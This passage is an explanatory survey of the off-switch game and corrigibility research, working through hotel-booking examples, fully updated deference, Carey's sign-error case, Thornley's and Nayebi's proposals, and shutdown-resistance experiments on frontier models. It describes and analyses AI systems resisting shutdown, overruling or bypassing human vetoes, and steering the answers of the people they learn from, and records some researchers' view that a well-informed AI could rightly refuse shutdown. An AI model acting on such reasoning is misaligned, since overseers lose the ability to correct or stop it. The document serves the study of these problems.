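The robot can therefore be highly confident in its plan and still want to keep the switch working. Alice will let the plan continue if it is good for her and stop it if it is bad, which is what the robot wants too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to Good's theorem on free information, because the robot learns from her decision whether U is positive.

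Waiting helps the robot only if Alice's decision depends on U. Suppose lightning, instead of Alice, might cut the power while the robot waits. The robot would then get U with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, so waiting would never have a higher expected value than both acting and stopping. The robot in this game therefore has no reason to stay exposed to random shutdowns.

### The hotel example

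In *Human Compatible*, Russell illustrates the game with a machine deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. In Neth's numerical version, the machine assigns equal probability to every value of U, the hotel's value to Alice, from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth the average, 10. If the machine defers, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 to her on average, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Deferring gains 8 because it lets Alice prevent a bad booking. There is a 40% chance that she would dislike the hotel, with an average loss of 20, and 0.4 × 20 = 8.

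Neth also considers a more confident machine, which thinks U lies between −10 and 90. Booking at once is now worth 40, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The machine still defers but gains only half a unit by doing so, and a small flaw in the arrangement could outweigh that gain.

### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, however good or bad the hotel is. Let G be the average of max(U, 0), which is what a perfect judge would get for her, and let L be the average of max(−U, 0), which is the loss a perfect judge would prevent. Booking at once is worth G − L. If the machine defers, Alice approves good hotels with probability 1 − e and bad ones with probability e, so deferring is worth (1 − e)G − eL. Deferring is better when

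(1 − e)G − eL > G − L, which simplifies to e < L / (G + L)

| Range of U | G | L | Booking at once | Deferring | Error rate at which deferring stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 18 − 26e | 8/26, or about 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 40.5 − 41e | 0.5/41, or about 1.2% |

A more confident machine would tolerate fewer mistakes from the human. If it is certain that the hotel is good, L is 0, and any chance of human error is enough to make it book without asking. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

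Alice can make two kinds of mistake, and they have very different effects. Wängberg and colleagues worked out the general case, in which the robot can have any beliefs about U and the human can err in any pattern. The robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. If she blocks good actions with probability r and permits bad ones with probability q, the robot prefers acting to deferring when

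r × G > (1 − q) × L

If Alice's only mistake is approving bad hotels, r is 0, and the confident machine never does better by booking without her. If her only mistake is rejecting good hotels, the machine stops deferring once r passes 0.5/40.5, again about 1.2%. Almost all of the machine's reason to bypass her is therefore the chance that she will reject a hotel she would have liked.

To get this result, Wängberg and colleagues treat a fallible human as a rational one whose utility function is sometimes reversed. Benavoli and colleagues object that nobody tries to minimise their own utility, and that the robot in this model never learns from what the human does. The first objection matters little when there are only two options, because any mistake means picking the worse one. The second objection matters more. In Benavoli and colleagues' own model, the robot does learn from the human's stated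 preferences. It still always leaves the decision to a perfectly rational human, and in the variants they studied, the human has no reason to lie to the robot.

People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with the noisily rational model from the section on inferring utility functions, under which Alice approves with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)). With β = 0.2, she has a 45% chance of approving a hotel worth −1 to her, but only a 12% chance of approving one worth −10. Averaged over the confident machine's beliefs, her error rate is about 6%. That is five times the 1.2% limit, yet deferring is still worth 40.2, compared with 40 for booking at once, because most of her mistakes concern hotels that she barely likes or dislikes. The machine stops deferring only when β falls below about 0.15, where her error rate is about 8%.

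If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring to a fallible human splits into two parts:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

Here π(U) is the probability that she permits an action worth U, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises as U increases. The first part is what the robot gains because her decisions follow U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second part is what the robot would lose by deferring if she overruled it at random.

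Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants. Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justified strengthened its incentive to defer, but also made it less useful, because it used the signal badly. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, since asking for approval doesn't help much if the robot has proposed the wrong action.

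### Does valuing information mean letting Alice decide?

Neth's first objection to the off-switch result is that Good's theorem doesn't apply to some rational agents, who don't value free information. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a decision theory that lets agents give extra weight to the worst outcomes. An agent that follows it may turn down free evidence because the evidence could be misleading. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also have reason to avoid evidence.

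A machine that maximises expected utility might still doubt that it will update correctly, and the theorem doesn't cover a machine with that doubt. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and a physical machine can malfunction. Neth argues that a sufficiently advanced machine would probably recognise this, and could then rationally refuse some free information.

A referee suggested that if unusual decision rules make machines less safe, people should not build machines that use them. Neth answers that many people are themselves averse to risk and may want their machines to share that attitude. But such rules make little difference in the original game if Alice is perfectly rational and her "no" cuts the power directly. Deferring then gives max(U, 0), which is at least as good as acting or stopping whatever U is, not only on average. Even a machine that focuses on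 the worst case has no reason to avoid deferring, and it doesn't need to update its beliefs because it has no decision to make after Alice answers. Unusual decision rules matter when the machine has to interpret Alice's answer and then choose what to do.

The second objection is that deferring is different from learning. Suppose the confident machine thinks that Alice's answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, and she says no. By Bayes's rule, there is now an 84% chance that she dislikes the hotel. But if she dislikes it she loses only 5 on average, and if she likes it she gains 45. Booking it anyway has an expected value of

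0.84 × (−5) + 0.16 × 45 ≈ 3

which is more than the 0 the machine gets by obeying. A machine that was free to choose after hearing her answer would book the hotel whatever she said. Hearing the answer would do no harm, as Good's theorem requires, and would leave the machine's expected utility at 40. Letting her answer settle the matter would reduce it to 39.7. So the machine can be perfectly willing to listen to Alice and still have a reason to keep her from deciding.

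Her answers could mislead the machine if, for example, it misheard her, or she was lying, bargaining or deceiving herself. Designers could try to make the machine ignore these possibilities, but it would then have a poor model of people. Neth points out that such a machine would do badly at tasks like the negotiation game *Diplomacy*, and doubts that anyone would give it important work.

One reply is that a machine *should* overrule people when it has good reason to think they are mistaken. Neth accepts this if the machine's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch was meant to protect people when designers fail to write down the right objective, and there is little reason to think they will find it easier to write down the right initial beliefs. A machine with absurdly confident beliefs about what Alice wants will treat her objections as mistakes, and those same beliefs are why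 it needed correcting.

Another reply is that a machine might defer to people in nearly every case, even without a guarantee that it always will. Neth answers that a single failure to defer could do lasting harm if the action is irreversible, as in Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. He also sees no reason to expect such failures to be very rare, since people often send misleading signals. How much reason the machine has to bypass people depends on the kind of mistake they might make. It has little reason to bypass Alice because she is confused about hotels she barely cares about, but it has a strong reason to bypass people if there is even a small chance that they will wrongly reject a plan it considers enormously valuable.

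### When obedience loses value

The toddler's car is an easy case because a bystander can see who is right. Usually the robot has to work out from a person's orders both what she wants and whether an order is a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order each round and may follow it or do something else. The robot estimates the human's reward function from all her orders so far and takes the action that scores best on that estimate.

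"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that always obeys will carry out her mistakes, so a robot can do better only by sometimes disobeying. The extra reward it earns over an always-obedient robot is called the "autonomy advantage". In the long run, this advantage is largest for the people who make the most mistakes, but the robot takes longer to earn it because their orders are less informative.

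This favours disobedience only if the robot has a good model of what people care about. Suppose the booking program accounts for price, distance and noise, but not cats. Alice, who is allergic to cats, orders a hotel that is middling on all three compared with the alternatives. No weighting of price, distance and noise makes that hotel the best one, so the program infers that she made a mistake and books another, which could be the guesthouse with the cats.

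Milli and colleagues simulated robots with ten possible actions and a human who cared about ten features. Robots whose models left out some of those features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always followed orders. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to, but still did better than the always-obedient robot. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

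They also found a reason not to use the theoretically best robot, which combines the human's orders with its initial beliefs. It can go wrong if it misjudges how reliably she chooses. A simpler robot picks the reward function that makes her orders most likely. Misjudging her reliability doesn't change this robot's actions, and it follows her first order whenever at least one reward function it can represent would make that order the best one.

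The robot can use that last property to check its own model. It obeys every order for a trial period, and for each one it calculates whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something the human cares about, so it keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the unmodified one when the model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't.

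### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, Alice knows everything relevant about the action, but a capable machine may have information that she lacks. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each player see only part of the situation. They found that a machine may then do better by acting alone, even if the human is perfectly rational and both want exactly the same thing.

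In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant has some code for the job, which was written for one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
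|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission. On version 1.0, the human faces an equal chance of +3 and −5, so she says no. On version 2.0, she faces an equal chance of −1 and +5, so she says yes. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. Running legacy code yields 3 on the right version and −1 on the wrong one, for a total of 2. When the assistant waits, the human can infer that the code is modern, and she permits it only on version 2.0, for a payoff of 5. The average over the four cases rises to (2 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best they can do without talking, so an assistant that wants only to help her will sometimes act without asking her.

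If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could approve exactly the two combinations that work, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the pair loses nothing if the machine always defers, provided the machine can pass on everything it has observed or the human already knows everything relevant that it knows. Likewise, the pair loses nothing if the machine never defers, provided it already knows everything relevant that the human knows or she can tell it everything.

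Between these extremes, precautions that seem sensible can make the assistant defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the full number, the best plan has it run one kind of code without asking. Because the assistant no longer always waits, waiting warns her that the other kind is present, and the full number lets her make better use of that warning. Garber and colleagues also found cases where making the machine less informed, or letting it send one more kind of message, makes it defer less often.

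Some of these effects persist without such coordination, when the human ignores what the machine's waiting might mean. In that case, giving her better information can lower the payoff they share, so the machine could have a reason to keep it from her.

What makes one machine defer to a human may not work when there are two. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) modelled two machines that were unsure whether their interests conflicted. In some cases, one of them became more willing to accept supervision as the human became *less* rational.

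Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoids these reversals by rewarding deference directly. The assistant scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off, which outweighs everything it could gain from the task. Further scores, also ranked above the task, cover keeping the switch working, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects. The assistant then waits whatever each side knows and however often the human makes mistakes. But its uncertainty about what she wants is no longer the reason it waits, and waiting can reduce what it gains from the task. If it couldn't send messages in the file-deletion game, it would get 1 instead of 1.75.

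### What the result takes for granted

The off-switch game assumes that asking the human does no harm. In the confident hotel case, deferring gains only 0.5, so if interrupting Alice did more harm than that, the machine would book without her. Garber and colleagues keep the assumption that asking is harmless and cite work by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showing that the main results need it. They also assume that both players know the rules of the game, so Alice knows that the machine has left her a choice.

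Her decision is also the only evidence about U that the machine can get. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation. If the machine could learn about U in some other way, it might disable the switch, collect the evidence and then decide for itself whether to act. The game has only one round, so it doesn't cover a machine that plans over a longer period.

The machine's goal must really be Alice's utility, and the machine must be unsure what that utility is. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that a capable agent that treats its goal as settled will usually see people's power to overrule it as a drawback. This can be true even if the goal is human welfare, because the agent could make a veto less likely to be used without hurting anybody. Clark accepts that an agent with well-calibrated doubts about its goal would prefer to keep the veto, provided the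 people who hold it are rational enough.

Finally, the machine's initial beliefs have to give some probability to the mistake that Alice needs to correct. If the designers gave no weight to the possibility that a hotel could harm her, L is 0 and the machine gains nothing by asking. *Human Control* (2023) lists an inaccurate prior and a less rational human as reasons why such machines may ignore instructions. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that a shutdown button should be a last resort that works even if programmers have made large errors elsewhere in the system. It recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could rigorously verify. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the machine leaves the button alone only because of its beliefs about Alice, which may be what the programmers got wrong.

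## What remains of deference after learning

The off-switch game lasts one round, but a program that serves Alice for years will learn about her as it goes, and it will gain less and less by deferring. Suppose it starts with the beliefs from the hotel example, in which U, the hotel's value to Alice, could be anything from −40 to 60. Over the following months it narrows that range around the same average of 10. The formulas from the off-switch game then give these results:

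| Range of U | Gain from deferring if Alice never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 8 | 31% |
| −20 to 40 | 3.3 | 20% |
| −10 to 30 | 1.25 | 10% |
| −2 to 22 | 0.08 | 0.8% |
| 0 to 20 | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, the hotel could still be worth anywhere from 1 to 19 to Alice, but the program has ruled out every negative value, so it has no reason to ask her. If she might wrongly say no, it does better by booking without asking. This does her no harm if the range is right.

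### Learning first and acting afterwards

One hope is that a machine would let people shut it down because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, object that the machine has a better option, which is to learn what the people know and then pursue the goal itself. They call this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

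*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that considers it equally likely that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, which is strong evidence against blue.

Suppose the right product scores 100 and the wrong one 0. Guessing between the two remaining products has an expected score of 50, and so does making half of each. If the AI lets the programmer switch it off, people will make the product they want on their own, less efficiently, for a score of perhaps 70. Shutting down is therefore better than guessing. With a hundred equally likely theories left, a guess would have an expected score of only 1, and the case for shutting down would be stronger.

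But an AI that stays on, finds out which product people want and then makes it will score 100, minus whatever it loses in finding out. Having more theories to choose from doesn't change this, provided the AI can learn which is right. Even if it only expects to find out next month, it has a reason to keep people away from the switch today.

In the off-switch game, the booking program's only evidence about U is Alice's decision. Suppose it could instead disable the switch and discover U for itself. That would be worth 18, the same as deferring to Alice if she never erred. If she errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth only 15.4, so the program would gain 2.6 by learning U without her.

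Yudkowsky argues that giving the AI doubts it can't resolve by watching people defeats the purpose. The AI has a reason to let people take over only if their actions tend to match the right utility function, and in that case watching them will reveal the function. If people act in ways that suit all the remaining candidate functions fairly well, the AI can probably find an action that suits all the candidates even better. If no evidence bears on the question, the AI will maximise the average of the candidates, as the agent with the wire did.

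The AI would also resist changes to its learning rule, since a new rule would lead it to maximise something else. To accept correction, it would have to believe that its conclusions will be wrong even after taking people's objections into account. Yudkowsky compares this to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which a reliable predictor tells a traveller that Death will be waiting in whichever city he chooses. He offers the comparison as a research direction, not a design.

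### When a protest changes nothing

Suppose the program's rule for learning about Alice is wrong because, as in the earlier example, its candidate utility functions leave out cats. A guesthouse is cheap, central and quiet, so the program's evidence narrows U to between 0 and 20, as in the last row of the table. But the guesthouse has cats and Alice is allergic to them, so the true value of U is −500. She sees the booking and tells the program to cancel it.

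The program gives every negative value of U a probability of zero, and under Bayes's rule no evidence can raise that probability. Her protest may lower the program's estimate of U from 10 towards 0, because people object more often to hotels they barely like, but no number of protests can lower it below 0. The program therefore treats her protests as a mistake and keeps the booking if it can.

A wrong rule can have a similar effect even if the program gives the truth some probability. An earlier version of the program saw Alice, a light sleeper, repeatedly pick the first hotel on a list, and put the probability that she was a commuter above 99.9%. Under its rule, the odds that she is a commuter fall by a factor of about four each time she turns down the station hotel for the guesthouse. She would have to do so seven times in a row before "light sleeper" became the more probable explanation.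 If the rule treated complaints as a habit of hers, equally likely whether or not she disliked the hotel, her complaints would not change the probabilities at all.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an example in which a person can't correct a robot even though the robot considers the right goal quite possible. They are building a shape out of blocks. Each has one block left to place, and the person goes first. One design needs both blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assumes that the person moves as she would if building alone. Under that assumption, someone who wanted the second design would be equally likely to place the side block or the top block first.

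Suppose she wants the first design, and the robot gives it a 30% chance. If she puts her block at the side, the robot's estimate rises only to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%, so it puts its own block on top. If she puts her block on top, she spoils her own design. Either way, she doesn't get the shape she wants, and the same happens whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong design.

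A better model of the person solves this problem. If the robot expects her to choose informative moves, it can infer from a block placed at the side that she wants the first design, because someone who wanted the second would have started on top. The robot will then build what she wants, whatever probability it first gave each design. This result applies to games in which signalling doesn't reduce the reward, and it assumes that she is almost perfectly rational and that the right design is among those the robot considers.

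Even a program that has learned Alice's tastes correctly may overrule her. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a human and an AI with the same tastes can make different decisions if they hold different beliefs about the world. For example, Alice may turn down a hotel because she has heard the street is dangerous, while the program is sure the street is safe.

### A sign error and a shutdown button

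In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey shows that one wrong sign in a program's code can make it ignore correction. His numbers fit the hotel example, where the station hotel is worth 1 to Alice and the guesthouse is worth 2 if she has no allergy and −50 if she has one. Both cases are equally likely. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, which would make the program value the guesthouse at 54 for an allergic guest. The program doesn't account for the possibility that its formula is wrong.

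A faulty program prefers the guesthouse whether or not Alice is allergic, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. It may learn from her instructions that she is allergic, but that only makes it rate the guesthouse higher. The allergy and the fault coincide 5% of the time, so she loses 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 on average. Since no booking is worth more than 2 to her, she would be better off without the program, whatever instructions she gave it.

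Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the program decides for itself whether to obey. If engineers hard-code it to obey, Alice can ask for the station hotel and press the button if the program heads for the guesthouse instead. She gets 1 from a working program and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty program will bypass the button if it has another way to book the guesthouse.

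Carey considers two repairs. One gives the program a large reward for shutting down, but then working programs shut down too, and the average falls to 0. The other gives it a reward equal to what it expects to lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the button is slightly worse for the program than leaving it in place, but fails if avoiding it is slightly better.

The trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which a robot checks its model against a person's orders, can also miss an error. Carey imagines a program that can't tell two actions apart. During the trial, the person always chooses the better action, and the program "predicts" her choice correctly every time because it treats the two as one. After passing the trial, it always carries out the worse action.

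Carey chose the 10% fault rate for illustration, so we can't use his examples to estimate how often real systems would fail like this. But the examples do show why the theorems about deference don't cover such systems. The theorems assume that the robot draws correct conclusions about the human's reward from what it observes. A robot with the wrong formula doesn't draw correct conclusions, and more observations won't fix the formula.

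### Is this an objection to utility uncertainty?

Russell thinks the MIRI argument misunderstands his proposal. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports an exchange with Yudkowsky in which Russell says that the AI in the argument is certain of a terrible utility function, which could happen only if its designers had given all the better ones a probability of zero. An AI with a broad prior would act cautiously and ask permission while it still had something to learn. Russell adds that a small error might not matter much. If maximising a slightly wrong function gave people 99.9% of what the right one would, they would probably still do much better than by their own efforts.

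Yudkowsky answers that an AI can stop asking before it is certain, because it will stop once it no longer expects more evidence to be worth the effort of getting it. He expects that, with any learning rule people now know how to write, the AI's average utility function at that point would be far from what people value. He accepts that a rule for learning human values could be much simpler than the values themselves. But the AI wouldn't let people fix an imperfect rule, and they would never need to switch the AI off if the rule were perfect.

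The main disagreement is about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell's 99.9% describes how well people end up doing, not how closely the learned function resembles the right one. Designers can't assume that a nearly correct function will have nearly the right results. In Skalse and Abate's work on inferring rewards, a difference of 0.01 in the discount factor was enough to make a learned function very harmful.

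Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, argues that fully updated deference isn't a separate problem. Suppose the right utility function is among the AI's candidates and the AI reasons well. If it refuses to shut down because it can achieve a utility of 100 where people would achieve 70, shutting it down would be a mistake by people's own standards. If its refusal is bad for people, it must have a false belief, and designers should fix whatever caused that belief. Vendrov worries that developers will select AIs for getting things done rather than for having accurate beliefs, but considers that a different objection.

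One reader replied that a more capable AI wouldn't necessarily correct such a mistake. Whether the AI is mistaken about Alice depends partly on the rule it uses to interpret her behaviour. If it applies a wrong rule perfectly, it won't find any error in its reasoning.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, thinks the argument is good against the hope that uncertainty about utility will keep an AI corrigible even if its prior or learning rule is wrong. Many researchers expect to make such a mistake and want corrigibility to protect people when they do. Uncertainty can't provide that protection once the AI has all the evidence, so designers would still need a learning rule that gives the right answer given unlimited data.

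Christiano is less worried about the period before that limit. He thinks realistic doubts about what people want are very unlikely to lead an AI to kill everyone, since people obviously don't want that. He reports that Russell hopes cognitive science can keep up with AI, so that machines always have a good enough model of human values. Christiano finds this mostly plausible if the approach only has to work for a short time, or if AI does much of the cognitive science.

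Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doesn't find the argument from fully updated deference very compelling, but he rejects utility uncertainty as a solution for superintelligent AI on other grounds. Building a set of candidate utility functions that certainly includes the right one seems hard to him. So does interpreting behaviour correctly, because designers have to choose how probable each action is under each utility function, and the AI can't check those probabilities against the world. If both problems somehow went away, Shah would accept an AI that prevented people from shutting it down, because it would be serving them well.

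Yudkowsky, Vendrov and Shah therefore all think that an AI with the right prior and learning rule could safely refuse to shut down. Shah and Vendrov think the hard part is getting the prior and the rule right, while Yudkowsky stresses that people will probably get them wrong and so will need to correct the AI.

### Would permanent doubt help?

Several utility functions may fit all the evidence equally well, so a program might never become certain which is right. But like the agent with the wire, it would have no reason to hold back unless it expected to learn more. michaelcohen (2023), in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, suggests measuring this expected learning by how much the agent expects its beliefs to change over a given number of steps.

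An agent can't keep learning about a fixed set of candidate utility functions at a steady rate. If it starts with 1,000 equally likely functions, it needs about 10 bits of information to identify the right one, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. It can't expect to learn more than that in total, so the amount it expects to learn at each step must shrink towards zero, whether or not it ever becomes certain.

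Suppose the program's evidence has left it with two equally likely candidates for Alice's utility function. The hotel is worth 30 to her under one and −10 under the other. If her answers depend on which candidate is right, the program can use them to find out. If they don't, letting her decide is no better than flipping a coin, and the program will book the hotel because it is worth 10 on average.

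New situations can make the program defer to Alice for longer. She might travel to a country she has never visited, or her tastes might change, and the program would again have something to learn from her. It would keep deferring as long as it expected such changes and had no better way to learn about them.

Some of the remaining doubt may also be harmless. Shah gives the example of a household robot that never works out the best cleaning schedule but still cleans the house fairly regularly. The doubt matters when the remaining candidate utility functions differ on something important, such as whether Alice can safely sleep in a house with cats.

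### Corrigibility without doubt about the goal

Clark conjectures that trained agents will usually treat their goals as settled, so utility uncertainty wouldn't make them defer. Clark attributes to Christiano a rival view, that training an AI to defer could make corrigibility stable. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to modify any goal, not only the goal of serving a human, so that the agent shuts down when told to and doesn't try to cause or prevent the instruction.

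Nayebi's assistant always waits for permission in a single round, because its safety scores outweigh its task score by set margins. This guarantee assumes that the scores measure the right things. If the score for keeping the switch working ignored a backup power supply, the assistant could keep its points while the switch did nothing. Nayebi also proves that an assistant can be corrigible without being beneficial, or beneficial without being corrigible. To guarantee a benefit, he also assumes that the human always switches the assistant off when she expects its action to be worse than a shutdown.

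His theorem for longer interactions limits the chance that the assistant will ever act without approval, lie or do something irreversible, even if it has learned its scores with small errors. But the theorem requires each safety margin to be larger than 2Mγ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the largest total score possible in one step. The smallest margin is at most the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, and M is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Such an assistant would care less than a ninth as much about the next step as about the present one, but fully updated deference is a problem mainly for agents that plan much further ahead.

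Nayebi also proves that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary agent, such as one that an attacker has modified, will ever break these rules, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants agents to allow shutdown even if they have the wrong goals. He proposes to train them to have preferences only between "lives" of the same length, where a life ends when somebody shuts the agent down. An agent like this has no preference between a short life and a long one, and chooses between them at random. Suppose it wants to make paperclips and can give up one paperclip to block the off switch:

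| | Shut down today | Shut down tomorrow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 50% chance, 10 paperclips | 50% chance, 20 paperclips | 15 |
| Block the switch | 10% chance, 9 paperclips | 90% chance, 19 paperclips | 18 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips will block the switch. Thornley's agent ignores the chances of a short or long life and compares the results for each separately. It leaves the switch alone because doing so gives it 10 paperclips instead of 9 in a short life, and 20 instead of 19 in a long one.

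Thornley proves that an agent will behave like this if it has the preferences he describes and meets some further conditions. He assumes that developers can train such simple preferences more reliably than they can train human values. He also relies on the agent to make plans and stick to them, because otherwise somebody could exploit its missing preferences with a series of trades that left it worse off.

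Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this safety can require giving up too much. In a simple grid game he discusses, an agent has two moves to collect coins but can get three more moves by pressing a button. An ordinary agent will often press the button and collect more coins. An agent that is neutral about the length of the game will choose at random between a short game and a long one, however many extra coins the long one offers. Likewise, an AI with this neutrality would ignore the chance to do a lot of good by working for longer.

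Thorstad also questions whether researchers have shown that catastrophic AI would be hard to shut down. Thornley proved, under six assumptions, that an agent will stop people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what happens when nobody presses it. Thorstad replies that a request can change what an agent prefers. His dog wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI may want to continue until somebody asks it to stop, and then treat the request as a sign that continuing could be disastrous.

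The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning, so this reply works only if the AI interprets the request correctly. Thorstad accepts that an AI might be badly confused about what people want, or not care, but says people who expect this need to argue for it. Carey's examples show how such confusion could arise, but not that it is likely.

Thorstad examines another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which assumes that an AI is equally likely to learn any reward function that would make it perform optimally in training. It implies that in some new situations, most of these functions would favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that real models generalise from what they have learned. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one.

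In shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time when they weren't instructed to allow it. With that instruction, the rates were 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. DeepMind researchers later found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the instructions explained how to shut down, which suggests that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. But the tasks were mathematics problems, which give a model little reason to continue against a clear order, so the tests don't show how a model would behave if it were convinced that stopping would harm people.

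*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) leaves an agent's original goal and behaviour unchanged and adds a separate control layer. At each step, the layer decides whether to act or ask, while a human decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it. She can change the action only if the layer asks and she has chosen to oversee. In the main version, the layer and the human share one score, so the layer can't gain at her expense. The score falls sharply after an unsafe action and slightly for each question or check. Overman and Bayati prove a similar result for some games without a shared score, if being asked doesn't in itself benefit the human.

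They tested this on a grid. The agent first learned an efficient route to a goal, and then they put lava across the route in three places. The simulated human could recognise dangerous moves and replace them with random safe ones, but didn't know the way to the goal. After training, the agent reached the goal without touching the lava, and both sides intervened about 28% of the time. The method also reduced safety violations when two language models played the agent and the human in more realistic tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock.

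Deference can survive learning in this design because the original agent never changes. It keeps heading for the lava, so the layer still has a reason to ask. But the designers have to specify which actions are unsafe, and the human can't intervene when the layer doesn't ask. If the designers forgot to include booking a guesthouse with cats for an allergic guest, the layer would learn that asking Alice about it only lowered the score, and would stop asking.

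## Why a learner may influence the people it learns from

A program that keeps asking Alice questions can affect her answers through when it asks, how it words the question and what it tells her beforehand. When it asks about a fact, such as whether the guesthouse has a lift, it does best with the true answer, because a false one would spoil its plans. But when it asks about her values, her answer determines what will count as success. Some goals are easier to achieve than others, so the program may score better after one answer than after another, regardless of which is true.

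*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) uses the term *motivated value selection* for when an agent steers its own value learning in this way. Designers can't prevent this by giving the agent no values at the start, because an agent without values would have no reason to do anything, including learn. The agent could influence people's answers without threats or lies by asking when they are tired, using ambiguous words, or picking the person most likely to give a convenient answer.

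### Cake or death

Armstrong's main example comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the right utility function counts cakes and a 50% chance that it counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and before acting it can ask its programmer which function is right. What it expects to gain depends on how it treats the answer:

| How the agent evaluates its options | Ask honestly | Force the answer "death" | Don't ask |
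|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever it will believe at the end | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| The same, but a forced answer is no evidence | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| By what it believes now | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the programmer answers honestly, the agent scores 2 on average, because it will either bake one cake and score 1 or cause three deaths and score 3. But if it scores outcomes by whatever it will later believe, it can get 3 by forcing the programmer to say "death". It favors that answer only because deaths are easier to produce than cakes.

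If an agent treats a forced answer as no evidence, its credence stays at 50% after it forces one. Causing three deaths would then be worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent prefers to ask honestly.

An agent that judges its later actions by its present beliefs has the opposite fault. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake, which it now values at only 0.5. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is worth 1 on average, less than the 1.5 it expects from causing three deaths without asking, so it refuses to ask. Dewey's value learner avoids this mistake. But if its designers give it a learning rule that accepts the programmer's answer even when the learner has forced it, the learner will force the answer.

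A face-value rule also causes trouble when the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it predicts that the programmer would say "cake". Under the rule, it stays at 50% until she says so. Asking is then worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. A child reasons this way when he takes a cookie without asking because he knows his mother would say no. If the choice were between three cakes and one death, the agent would give up some utility to get the answer.

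### Conclusions the agent can't expect to shift

The incentive goes away if the agent's expected conclusion doesn't depend on its actions. For every candidate function U and every action a, Armstrong's condition is

E[later probability that U is right | a] = present probability that U is right

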